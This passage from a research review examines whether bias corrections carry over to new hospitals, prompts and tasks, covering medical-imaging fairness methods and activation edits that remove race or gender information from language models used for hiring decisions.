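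In their chest X-ray experiment, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and they selected the training images so that sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested each network on the dataset's original test set, on a balanced version and on an inverted version in which sex pointed to the wrong diagnosis 95% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often a classifier could guess a patient's sex from the part of the activations meant for the disease, where 50% is chance:

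| Training method | AUROC, original | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, inverted | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79% | 79% | 46% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 88% | 88% | 84% | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 79% | 79% | 49% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88% | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 88% | 88% | 85% | 52% |

Rebalancing, which shows the network rare combinations more often, did as well as the best disentanglement methods on all three test sets, but it left much more information about sex in the activations. If Yang and colleagues' rule is right, the disentangled networks should be fairer at another hospital. Müller and Berens didn't test this, because all three test sets came from the same source as the training images. Their results show that a test with inverted proportions can fail to reveal a difference that might matter later. The balanced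 test didn't reveal even the standard network's reliance on sex, which became obvious only when the correlation was reversed.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that demographic information shouldn't be removed as a general policy, because removing it can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment deletes half of the images of women with the disease from both the training and test data, so it doesn't test whether the model that reveals the least demographic information is also the fairest at a new hospital.

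All the corrections in the Yang and Müller studies took place during training, so their results are only indirect evidence about post-hoc methods. They are most relevant for the decomposition, which applies to any model. They are least relevant for the selection rule, because deleting a demographic direction from a frozen network may also delete part of the disease signal.

### Corrections applied after training

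The clearest direct test, a second experiment by Schrouff and colleagues, went badly. They trained a network on the health records of intensive care patients in Boston to predict from the first 24 hours whether a patient would stay more than three days. The training data came from the hospital's medical, surgical and trauma units, and the test data came from 10,442 patients in its two cardiac units.

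The correction changed only the model's outputs, to equalise error rates across age groups. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was:

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Corrected model | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The retained gain is about −0.7, so the harm in the cardiac units was about 70% as large as the improvement in the general units. The equalised-odds gap in the cardiac units also grew, from 0.05 to 0.16. A version of the correction that enforced demographic parity did no better there.

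The original model's gap was about the same size in both settings, but its pattern differed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones. An adjustment that helps them in the general units would add to their advantage in the cardiac units, which may be why the correction backfired even in a small move between units of one hospital. Comparing only the size of the gap in the two settings would not have revealed this risk.

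Two methods that change more of the model have better results. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) froze a network trained on Stanford's chest X-rays and replaced its final layer with gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. They also tested the modified model on X-rays from Boston. Fairness gaps shrank most on both hospitals' images when they combined the new classifier with active learning, which prioritizes uncertain or underrepresented cases when adding training data.

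However, their measure of fairness makes the result hard to interpret. They compare the area under the precision-recall curve between demographic groups, and a classifier that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of patients who have the disease. In the Stanford data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so random guessing would produce a gap of nearly 7 points. If one group's disease rate is different at the next hospital, the gap can change even though the model ranks patients within each group just as well as before.

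The fine-tuning method of Yan and colleagues has been tested most broadly, on four skin datasets and two chest X-ray datasets from other sources, with gender, skin tone and age as the attributes. It was fairer than competing methods on this outside data, but that does not mean it kept the fairness gain it had made on data from the original source.

These studies don't establish that corrections to the features transfer while corrections to the outputs don't, because their data and measures also differ. Mottez and Yan tested their own methods, whereas Schrouff and colleagues used an existing correction and expected it to fail. The type of correction could still explain the results, since an adjustment for each age group copies the direction of the errors in the data used to fit it, while a better classifier might rely more on the disease at every hospital.

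Many proposed corrections are never tested at a second hospital. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for example, edits the X-rays themselves, but a limited computing budget confined its experiments to one dataset. It cites earlier work in which training on a mixture of three hospitals' data halved the demographic gaps, which suggests that varied training data may reduce the need for later correction.

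Findings are similar in fetal ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Of these, 27 tested a model on data from a centre not used in training, and 11 checked fairness across groups of mothers. None validated a bias correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after the researchers had finalised the method.

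### Recalibrating each shortcut group

Some post-hoc corrections can use a shortcut label for each new patient. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) apply such a correction to collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is again the chest tube.

A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of disease, 70% have it. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, and 25% of those without. A model that is calibrated in both groups has to start from a much higher probability whenever it sees a drain. Standard training tends to produce calibrated models, so Kina and Petersen argue that it produces reliance on the shortcut for the same reason. (The same tension appeared in Boston, where models with smaller fairness gaps on the "no disease" task tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.)

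Their remedy is to calibrate both groups as if the disease were equally common in each. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ with the disease and $\pi^*$ is the common share, the correction turns a calibrated probability $r$ into a probability $r'$ with the odds

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, this divides the odds of disease by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for everyone else. For example, a probability of 60% drops to 33% for a patient with a drain, and a probability of 50% rises to 75% for a patient without one, so the second patient now ranks above the first. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that ill and healthy patients count equally.

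They measured two AUROCs. The aligned one compares ill patients who have a drain with healthy patients who don't, and the misaligned one compares ill patients without a drain with healthy patients who have one. The first network in the table learned from the X-rays directly. The other two are large pretrained encoders that stayed frozen, with a small classifier on top:

| Network | Aligned AUROC, before → after | Misaligned AUROC, before → after |
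|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

The DenseNet's misaligned AUROC rose by 50 points and its aligned AUROC fell by about 27. A rising calibration curve can't reorder patients within a group, so the correction adds no diagnostic information. It only stops the presence of a drain from determining how a patient with one ranks against a patient without one. This is still useful, because patients without a drain are the ones whose collapsed lung may not have been noticed yet. The correction seems to have gone too far for the two pretrained encoders, which now do better on the misaligned comparison than on the aligned one.

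The method beat last-layer retraining on the DenseNet, but the CheXpert test set had only 100 images, so small differences between methods mean little. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the 50-point gain is evidence only about subpopulation shift.

At a new hospital, the curves should still fit if only the proportions of the four groups change. A new scanner could change the scores within each group, and then someone would have to refit the curves. The hospital would also need to know which patients have a drain. Kina and Petersen used a classifier to label the Stanford images and kept only its most confident predictions, but a hospital can't leave out the patients whose labels are less certain.

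### Oversampling and cropping in heart scans

Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) compared a generic bias correction with one aimed at a known cause in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*. Their networks outline the heart's chambers and muscle in magnetic resonance scans. The training set from UK Biobank, a large British research collection, had 4,221 White people and 15 Black people.

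The generic correction was oversampling, which repeats scans from the 15 so that the network trains on equal numbers from both groups. The targeted correction was cropping scans to the heart, because earlier work by the same team had traced much of the bias to areas outside it. One network found the heart, and a second, trained on cropped scans, outlined it. Both corrections require training, but cropping resembles removing an artifact from the input.

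They also tested the networks on 84 patients from St Thomas' Hospital in London, 54 of them Black and 30 White. The table gives median Dice scores, which run from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match:

| Method | UK Biobank: White / Black | Gap | St Thomas': White / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.896 / 0.846 | 0.050 | 0.886 / 0.879 | 0.007 |
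| Oversampling | 0.894 / 0.891 | 0.003 | 0.885 / 0.872 | 0.012 |
| Cropping | 0.959 / 0.937 | 0.021 | 0.917 / 0.903 | 0.014 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 / 0.941 | 0.016 | 0.928 / 0.920 | 0.008 |

(The published gaps differ slightly from the rounded scores.)

Oversampling nearly eliminated the gap in UK Biobank but didn't help at St Thomas'. Lee and colleagues see this as further evidence that generic corrections don't transfer. But the uncorrected network had no statistically significant gap at St Thomas', so there was little to correct, and with 84 patients the change from 0.007 to 0.012 could easily be noise.

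Cropping made the outlines more accurate for both groups at the new hospital, but not fairer. The gap between the groups was 0.007 for the uncorrected network, 0.014 with cropping alone, and 0.008 with cropping and oversampling. If Lee and colleagues had tested only the corrected networks at St Thomas', the gap of 0.008 would have looked like a fairness gain that carried over.

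## Do bias edits in language models carry over to new prompts and tasks?

A language model that screens job applications receives a new kind of input whenever an employer rewrites the prompt. Two studies from 2025 tested whether edits to race information in such models' activations still worked after the prompt or task changed. Karvonen and Marks found that their edit worked in every setting they tried. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that theirs could fail when a paragraph was reformatted as a bulleted list.

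### Résumé screening with company details

Karvonen and Marks gave each of 111 real résumés of IT workers names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, then asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Everything else in the résumé stayed the same, so a difference in interview rates must come from the name and pronouns. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

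With a simple prompt, the average gaps were below 2 points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and text from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's text, race gaps reached 12 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had race gaps of 6 to 9 points on the same prompt. Asking commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

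They took the race and gender directions from a different dataset, which contains 116 short scenarios that a language model wrote about decisions such as hiring and lending. They then applied affine concept editing at all layers and tokens. This method moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. The table gives the results on the Meta prompt, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

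| Model | Race gap, before → after | Gender gap, before → after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → 0.5 points | 0.3 → 0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → 0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 |

The remaining gap is always below 2.5% according to the paper's abstract, and below 2.4% according to its introduction. Both limits are correct for these averages, the largest of which is Mistral's gender gap of 2.37 points. Across all the tests of the edit, 14 of 20 such averages are below 1 point.

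But averaging over the instructions lets opposite gaps cancel. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another. If we ignore the direction of each gap, its average gender gap fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. The same calculation for race gives a drop from 10.3 to 1.6, so the main result holds. (Each rate comes from about 222 decisions, so a gap of a point or two with a single instruction could be noise.)

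The edit also changed how many candidates the models would interview. Gemma-3 12B's interview rate on the Meta prompt rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but raising White candidates' rate to match Black candidates' would have added only about 5 points to the overall rate. Black candidates' rate rose too, from 58.6% to 67.1%. In Mistral, Black candidates' rate fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while White candidates' rate hardly changed. The résumés aren't labeled for who deserved an interview, so these results can't show whether the decisions became more accurate.

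Two more tests changed the prompt again. The first used General Motors' text and the top-10% rule, and the edit reduced race gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to below 0.6. The second used résumés without names, where the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The edit reduced the largest gap from 7.6 points to 2.2. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the edit used a direction estimated from names and still removed most of the gap, which suggests that race caused much of it.

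This is strong evidence that an edit can carry over to new prompts. But the retained gain isn't meaningful here, because the models had almost no gap on the simple prompts, which left little to correct before the shift.

### How distributed alignment search finds race

Nguyen and Tan worked with two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They generated profiles of university applicants and job candidates, each with a few qualifications and a name that suggested the person was Asian, Black, Latino or White, and the model answered yes or no to each profile. Instructions against discrimination failed here too. "Do not discriminate" more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and some other wordings made it reject everyone.

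Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the models represent race. This method looks for a subspace (a set of directions) whose contents can be swapped between two applicants with the same effect as swapping their names.

Suppose Scott has good grades and Deandre has poor ones. The method first asks the model about an applicant with Scott's grades and Deandre's name. This gives the answer that a successful swap should produce. It then runs the model on Scott's original profile, but replaces part of the activations with the corresponding part from Deandre's:

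$$h' = P_R^{\perp}\, h_{\text{Scott}} + P_R\, h_{\text{Deandre}}$$

Here $P_R$ keeps the component of the activations inside the subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ over many such pairs until the swap gives the desired answers as often as possible. The language model's weights stay fixed.

On new pairs, the best subspace in Gemma gave the right answer 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring, compared with about 50% for an uninformative one. In LLaMA, the best figure was about 72%. These subspaces are large, with 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA.

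To correct the bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the contents of the subspace with the average over all races, at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. Setting the contents to zero instead made Gemma reject every job candidate, much as zeroing had damaged the Gemma-3 models in Karvonen and Marks's study.

### Moving the subspace to another prompt

Nguyen and Tan measure bias by comparing a model's decisions on the same qualifications across four races. They record each decision as 0 or 1, take the standard deviation of the four decisions, average it over all profiles and multiply by 100. A score of 0 means that race never changes a decision, and the maximum is 50.

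As controls, they removed a random subspace of the same size or replaced the whole activation vector with an average. The table gives Gemma's bias scores. Its first row is a test on the original task:

| Subspace from → tested on | Original | Race averaged | Random subspace removed | Everything averaged | Acceptance rate, original → race averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 0.00 | 11.94 | 55% → 60% |
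| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 20.67 | 66% → 70% |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 13.32 | 10.87 | 55% → 56% |
| Paragraph → list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 15.19 | 41% → 4% |
| List → paragraph | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | 7.31 | 57% → 59% |
| Race implied → race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 5.05 | 54% → 74% |
| Race stated → race implied | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | 20.71 | 57% → 69% |

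Removing the admissions subspace reduced the hiring score by 63%, a retained gain of about 0.6 relative to its effect on admissions. But removing a random subspace reduced it by 46%, so much of the improvement may have nothing to do with race.

In the list format, the score fell only because the model now rejected nearly everyone. A random subspace scored 0.00 on admissions for the same reason. Besides the layout, the new prompt changed the university's stated acceptance rate from 1% to 20%. A subspace learned from lists did work on paragraphs, which Nguyen and Tan find puzzling.

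Gemma favoured White applicants when names implied race, but when the prompt stated each applicant's race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging activations within the race subspace removed most of this difference. But averaging the whole activation vector worked about as well, so the result isn't evidence that the subspace had captured race.

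LLaMA's results were worse even on the original tasks. Averaging race lowered its admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised its hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84. When Nguyen and Tan applied the admissions subspace to hiring, the score fell to zero because the model accepted everyone. They also report that the edit failed when the prompt stated race, but the acceptance rates published for that test are identical to those for ordinary admissions and may be a copying error. LLaMA's results therefore provide little evidence about transfer, because the correction was unreliable even before the prompt or task changed.

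### Why might the two studies disagree?

The studies differ in at least five ways that could explain the results:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion |
| Place of the edit | Every layer and token | One layer, last token |
| Method for finding race | Average difference between groups | Search for a subspace that changes decisions |
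| Data for finding race | 116 varied scenarios | One prompt template for each task |
| Measure of bias | Gap in interview rates | Variation in decisions on the same profile |

The measure is the only one we can check from the published results. Opposite errors can cancel out in a gap between rates, but not in Nguyen and Tan's score. If a model accepts 10 out of 100 profiles only with a Black name and another 10 only with a White name, the gap between the groups is zero, but the score for these two races is 10.

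Nguyen and Tan's transfer from admissions to hiring looks much better when bias is measured as the gap between White and Black candidates' acceptance rates. That gap fell from 9.75 points to 0.75, a reduction of 92% instead of 63%. So the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. It can't explain the failure on lists, because an edit that makes a model reject nearly everyone has failed by any sensible measure.

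The evidence on model size is weak. In Karvonen and Marks's study, the edit lowered the MMLU score and changed interview rates more in the smaller Gemma-3 model than in the larger one. This might mean such edits do more damage to small models, but this comparison covers only two models. A test on small models could also find no bias to remove. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used the same résumés with small Gemma and Llama models and found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups.

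An edit at one layer and token doesn't change the name earlier in the prompt, so later layers can still use it. This seems to have happened in Nguyen and Tan's control, where replacing Gemma's whole activation vector at the last token lowered its admissions score only from 13.54 to 11.94. If each average used as a replacement included applicants of all races, the name must have influenced the decision by another route. Editing every layer and token would block more of these routes.

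The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring experiments, removing a random subspace at layer 12 made Gemma reject everyone, but removing one at layer 11 reduced the bias without this problem.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked a newer model, Gemma-3 12B, to approve or reject mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Approval rates showed no racial gap, but the average difference between the activations for Black and White names grew from layer to layer. Adding this difference to the activations in the middle layers could reverse the decision, but adding it in later layers had little effect. When they took the difference from a late layer and added it at layer 24, it changed decisions again. Late layers therefore still represent race, although the model mostly doesn't use it there.

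This result may not apply to ordinary prompts, because the added vectors were 5 to 40 times the average difference between names. The experiment also added race information, and the effect of removing it might not depend on the layer in the same way.

The method used to find race in the model could affect how well an edit transfers. Distributed alignment search optimizes a subspace to change the model's decision in the intended way, so with one prompt template, the subspace could include features that affect the decision only in that template. Karvonen and Marks instead used the average difference between groups, which doesn't depend on the model's decisions. But their data was also much more varied, so features specific to one scenario could have averaged out. They chose the synthetic scenarios partly because Nguyen and Tan had found poor transfer between templates.

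No experiment has separated the effects of model size, the location of the edit, the method for finding race in the model and the variety of the data. Running both methods on the same data in the same model, each at one layer and at all layers, would separate the effect of the method from that of the location. Repeating this with one template and with many would test the effect of data variety. The results so far favour Karvonen and Marks's combination of choices, but don't show which of those choices are necessary.

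### Steering vectors on unseen bias benchmarks

A steering vector shifts activations by a fixed amount in a chosen direction, usually away from biased answers, rather than setting them to a neutral value. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering vectors often generalised poorly to reworded prompts and had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Two studies have tested steering vectors on bias benchmarks that weren't used to compute them.

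In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for Mistral 7B from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks which of them forgot about it, though the text doesn't say. Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair containing a more stereotypical answer than the other. They chose the layer and strength using additional BBQ questions, then kept both fixed.

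Accuracy on new BBQ questions rose by 12.8 points on average. On CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the share of non-stereotypical answers rose by 8.3 points, about two-thirds of the BBQ gain, although the measures aren't quite the same. On StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypical and other sentences, the average gain was only 1 point. The score improved for gender and race but fell by 4.1 points for religion. MMLU accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 46.8%, a smaller loss than with fine-tuning or an instruction to be fair.

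In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) add a detector and apply the vector only when the activations look biased. They computed the vector from 110 BBQ examples and tested it on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt contained no example answers, accuracy rose by an average of 18 points on BBQ and 21 on UNQOVER, a benchmark that was not used to build the vector or the detector. This comparison probably understates how hard transfer is.

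The detector's training and validation data contained as many BBQ questions as the evaluation did, apparently the whole dataset, so the BBQ result isn't a reliable test of whether the edit carries over to new questions. UNQOVER's questions don't contain enough information to choose between the people they mention, so a model that always answered "not enough information" would get them all right. A vector that pushes models towards that answer would therefore do well even if it didn't affect stereotypes.

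There is some evidence for this explanation. BBQ also contains questions that have a definite answer. Applying the vector to every question, without the detector, usually lowered bias scores but reduced the overall accuracy of three models below its original level. Llama 3 8B, for example, fell from 71.0% to 62.2%, whereas with the detector it reached 90.2%.

The improvements were smaller on other kinds of task. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the likelihood of stereotypical and less stereotypical sentences, the models' preference for stereotypes fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. On CEB, where GPT-4 rates the bias in models' text continuations from 0 to 100, the rating fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points. Both studies thus found that vectors from multiple-choice questions worked best on other question-answering benchmarks. Since most of those benchmarks are also multiple choice, some of the transfer may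 depend on the answer format.

The detector did keep side effects small. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. The detector's training data included MMLU questions, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on two other knowledge tests that weren't in that data.

### From short patient stories to clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested a correction on increasingly realistic tasks. They used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2 to find the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race directly. The feature responded to words such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use and incarceration.

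When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the 2B model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Switching off the feature lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. Switching off the feature also worked better than the instruction for the two other conditions tested, high blood pressure in pregnancy and uterine fibroids.

They then gave the models more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. On these tasks, switching off the feature did not reliably reduce racial bias. The notes are much longer and contain other clues, so one feature may not capture every way race affects the answer.

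### Steering a transformer for tables

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) moved race vectors between two quite different prediction tasks in TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The UTICalc dataset is used to predict urinary tract infections in young children, and the COMPAS dataset is used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

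They computed each vector from pairs of records that differed in race. In the "flip" pairs, nothing else changed. In the other pairs, a language model also changed any features that it judged race would plausibly affect. The measure of unfairness was the average change in predicted probability between the two records of a pair. At the strength they chose for the main comparison, the vectors changed it as follows, where a negative number is an improvement:

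| Vector from | Tested on UTICalc | Tested on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, flip | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| UTICalc, language model | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS, flip | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| COMPAS, language model | −0.088 | −0.046 |

All four transfers to the other dataset reduced unfairness. The only failure was the COMPAS flip vector applied to COMPAS itself. It helped slightly at low strengths, but the effect reversed as the strength increased. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the flip pairs were unrealistic because they left features correlated with race unchanged. The UTICalc flip vector lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on UTICalc and 4.3 on COMPAS.

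They suggest that the model represents race in the same way in both tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The vector is added to both records in a pair, so the difference between them at that layer doesn't change. Only the later, nonlinear steps can make the predictions more similar, and they might do so for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose two records have log-odds of 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 73%. Adding 3 to both gives 95% and 98%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, and a gap caused by any other feature would shrink in the same way.

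Anderson and colleagues don't report a control with a random vector of the same length, which would help to test this. Nguyen and Tan's random subspace shows how much such a control can matter. Disabling the chosen layer also removed only 1.6% of the original effect of race, so most of the bias probably doesn't arise there.

### Newer models

No study published in 2026 seems to have repeated either study's edit on newer language models, though several studies have repeated the work on prompts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese résumés and found that they favoured women, even when told to ignore the candidate's name and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that subtle cultural clues in anonymised résumés, such as languages and clubs, biased 18 models. Asking for a rationale reduced the bias in some models and increased it in others. The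 candidates were Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian, so an edit based on a direction that separates Black from White names might do little to reduce this bias.

The direction of the bias can also change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, with no detectable gap in 2026. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job advert can lead to racial bias in either direction in open models. A vector that always pushes decisions towards one group could therefore increase the bias when the wording changes, which is a reason to prefer edits that move both groups to a midpoint.

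It isn't clear how much bias there is to correct in some of the newest models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no significant effect of demographic details on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. But running the same CVs again changed the shortlists at least as much as changing the demographic details did, so a small bias could have gone undetected. A test of a bias edit on these models would need repeated runs to tell a real improvement from chance.
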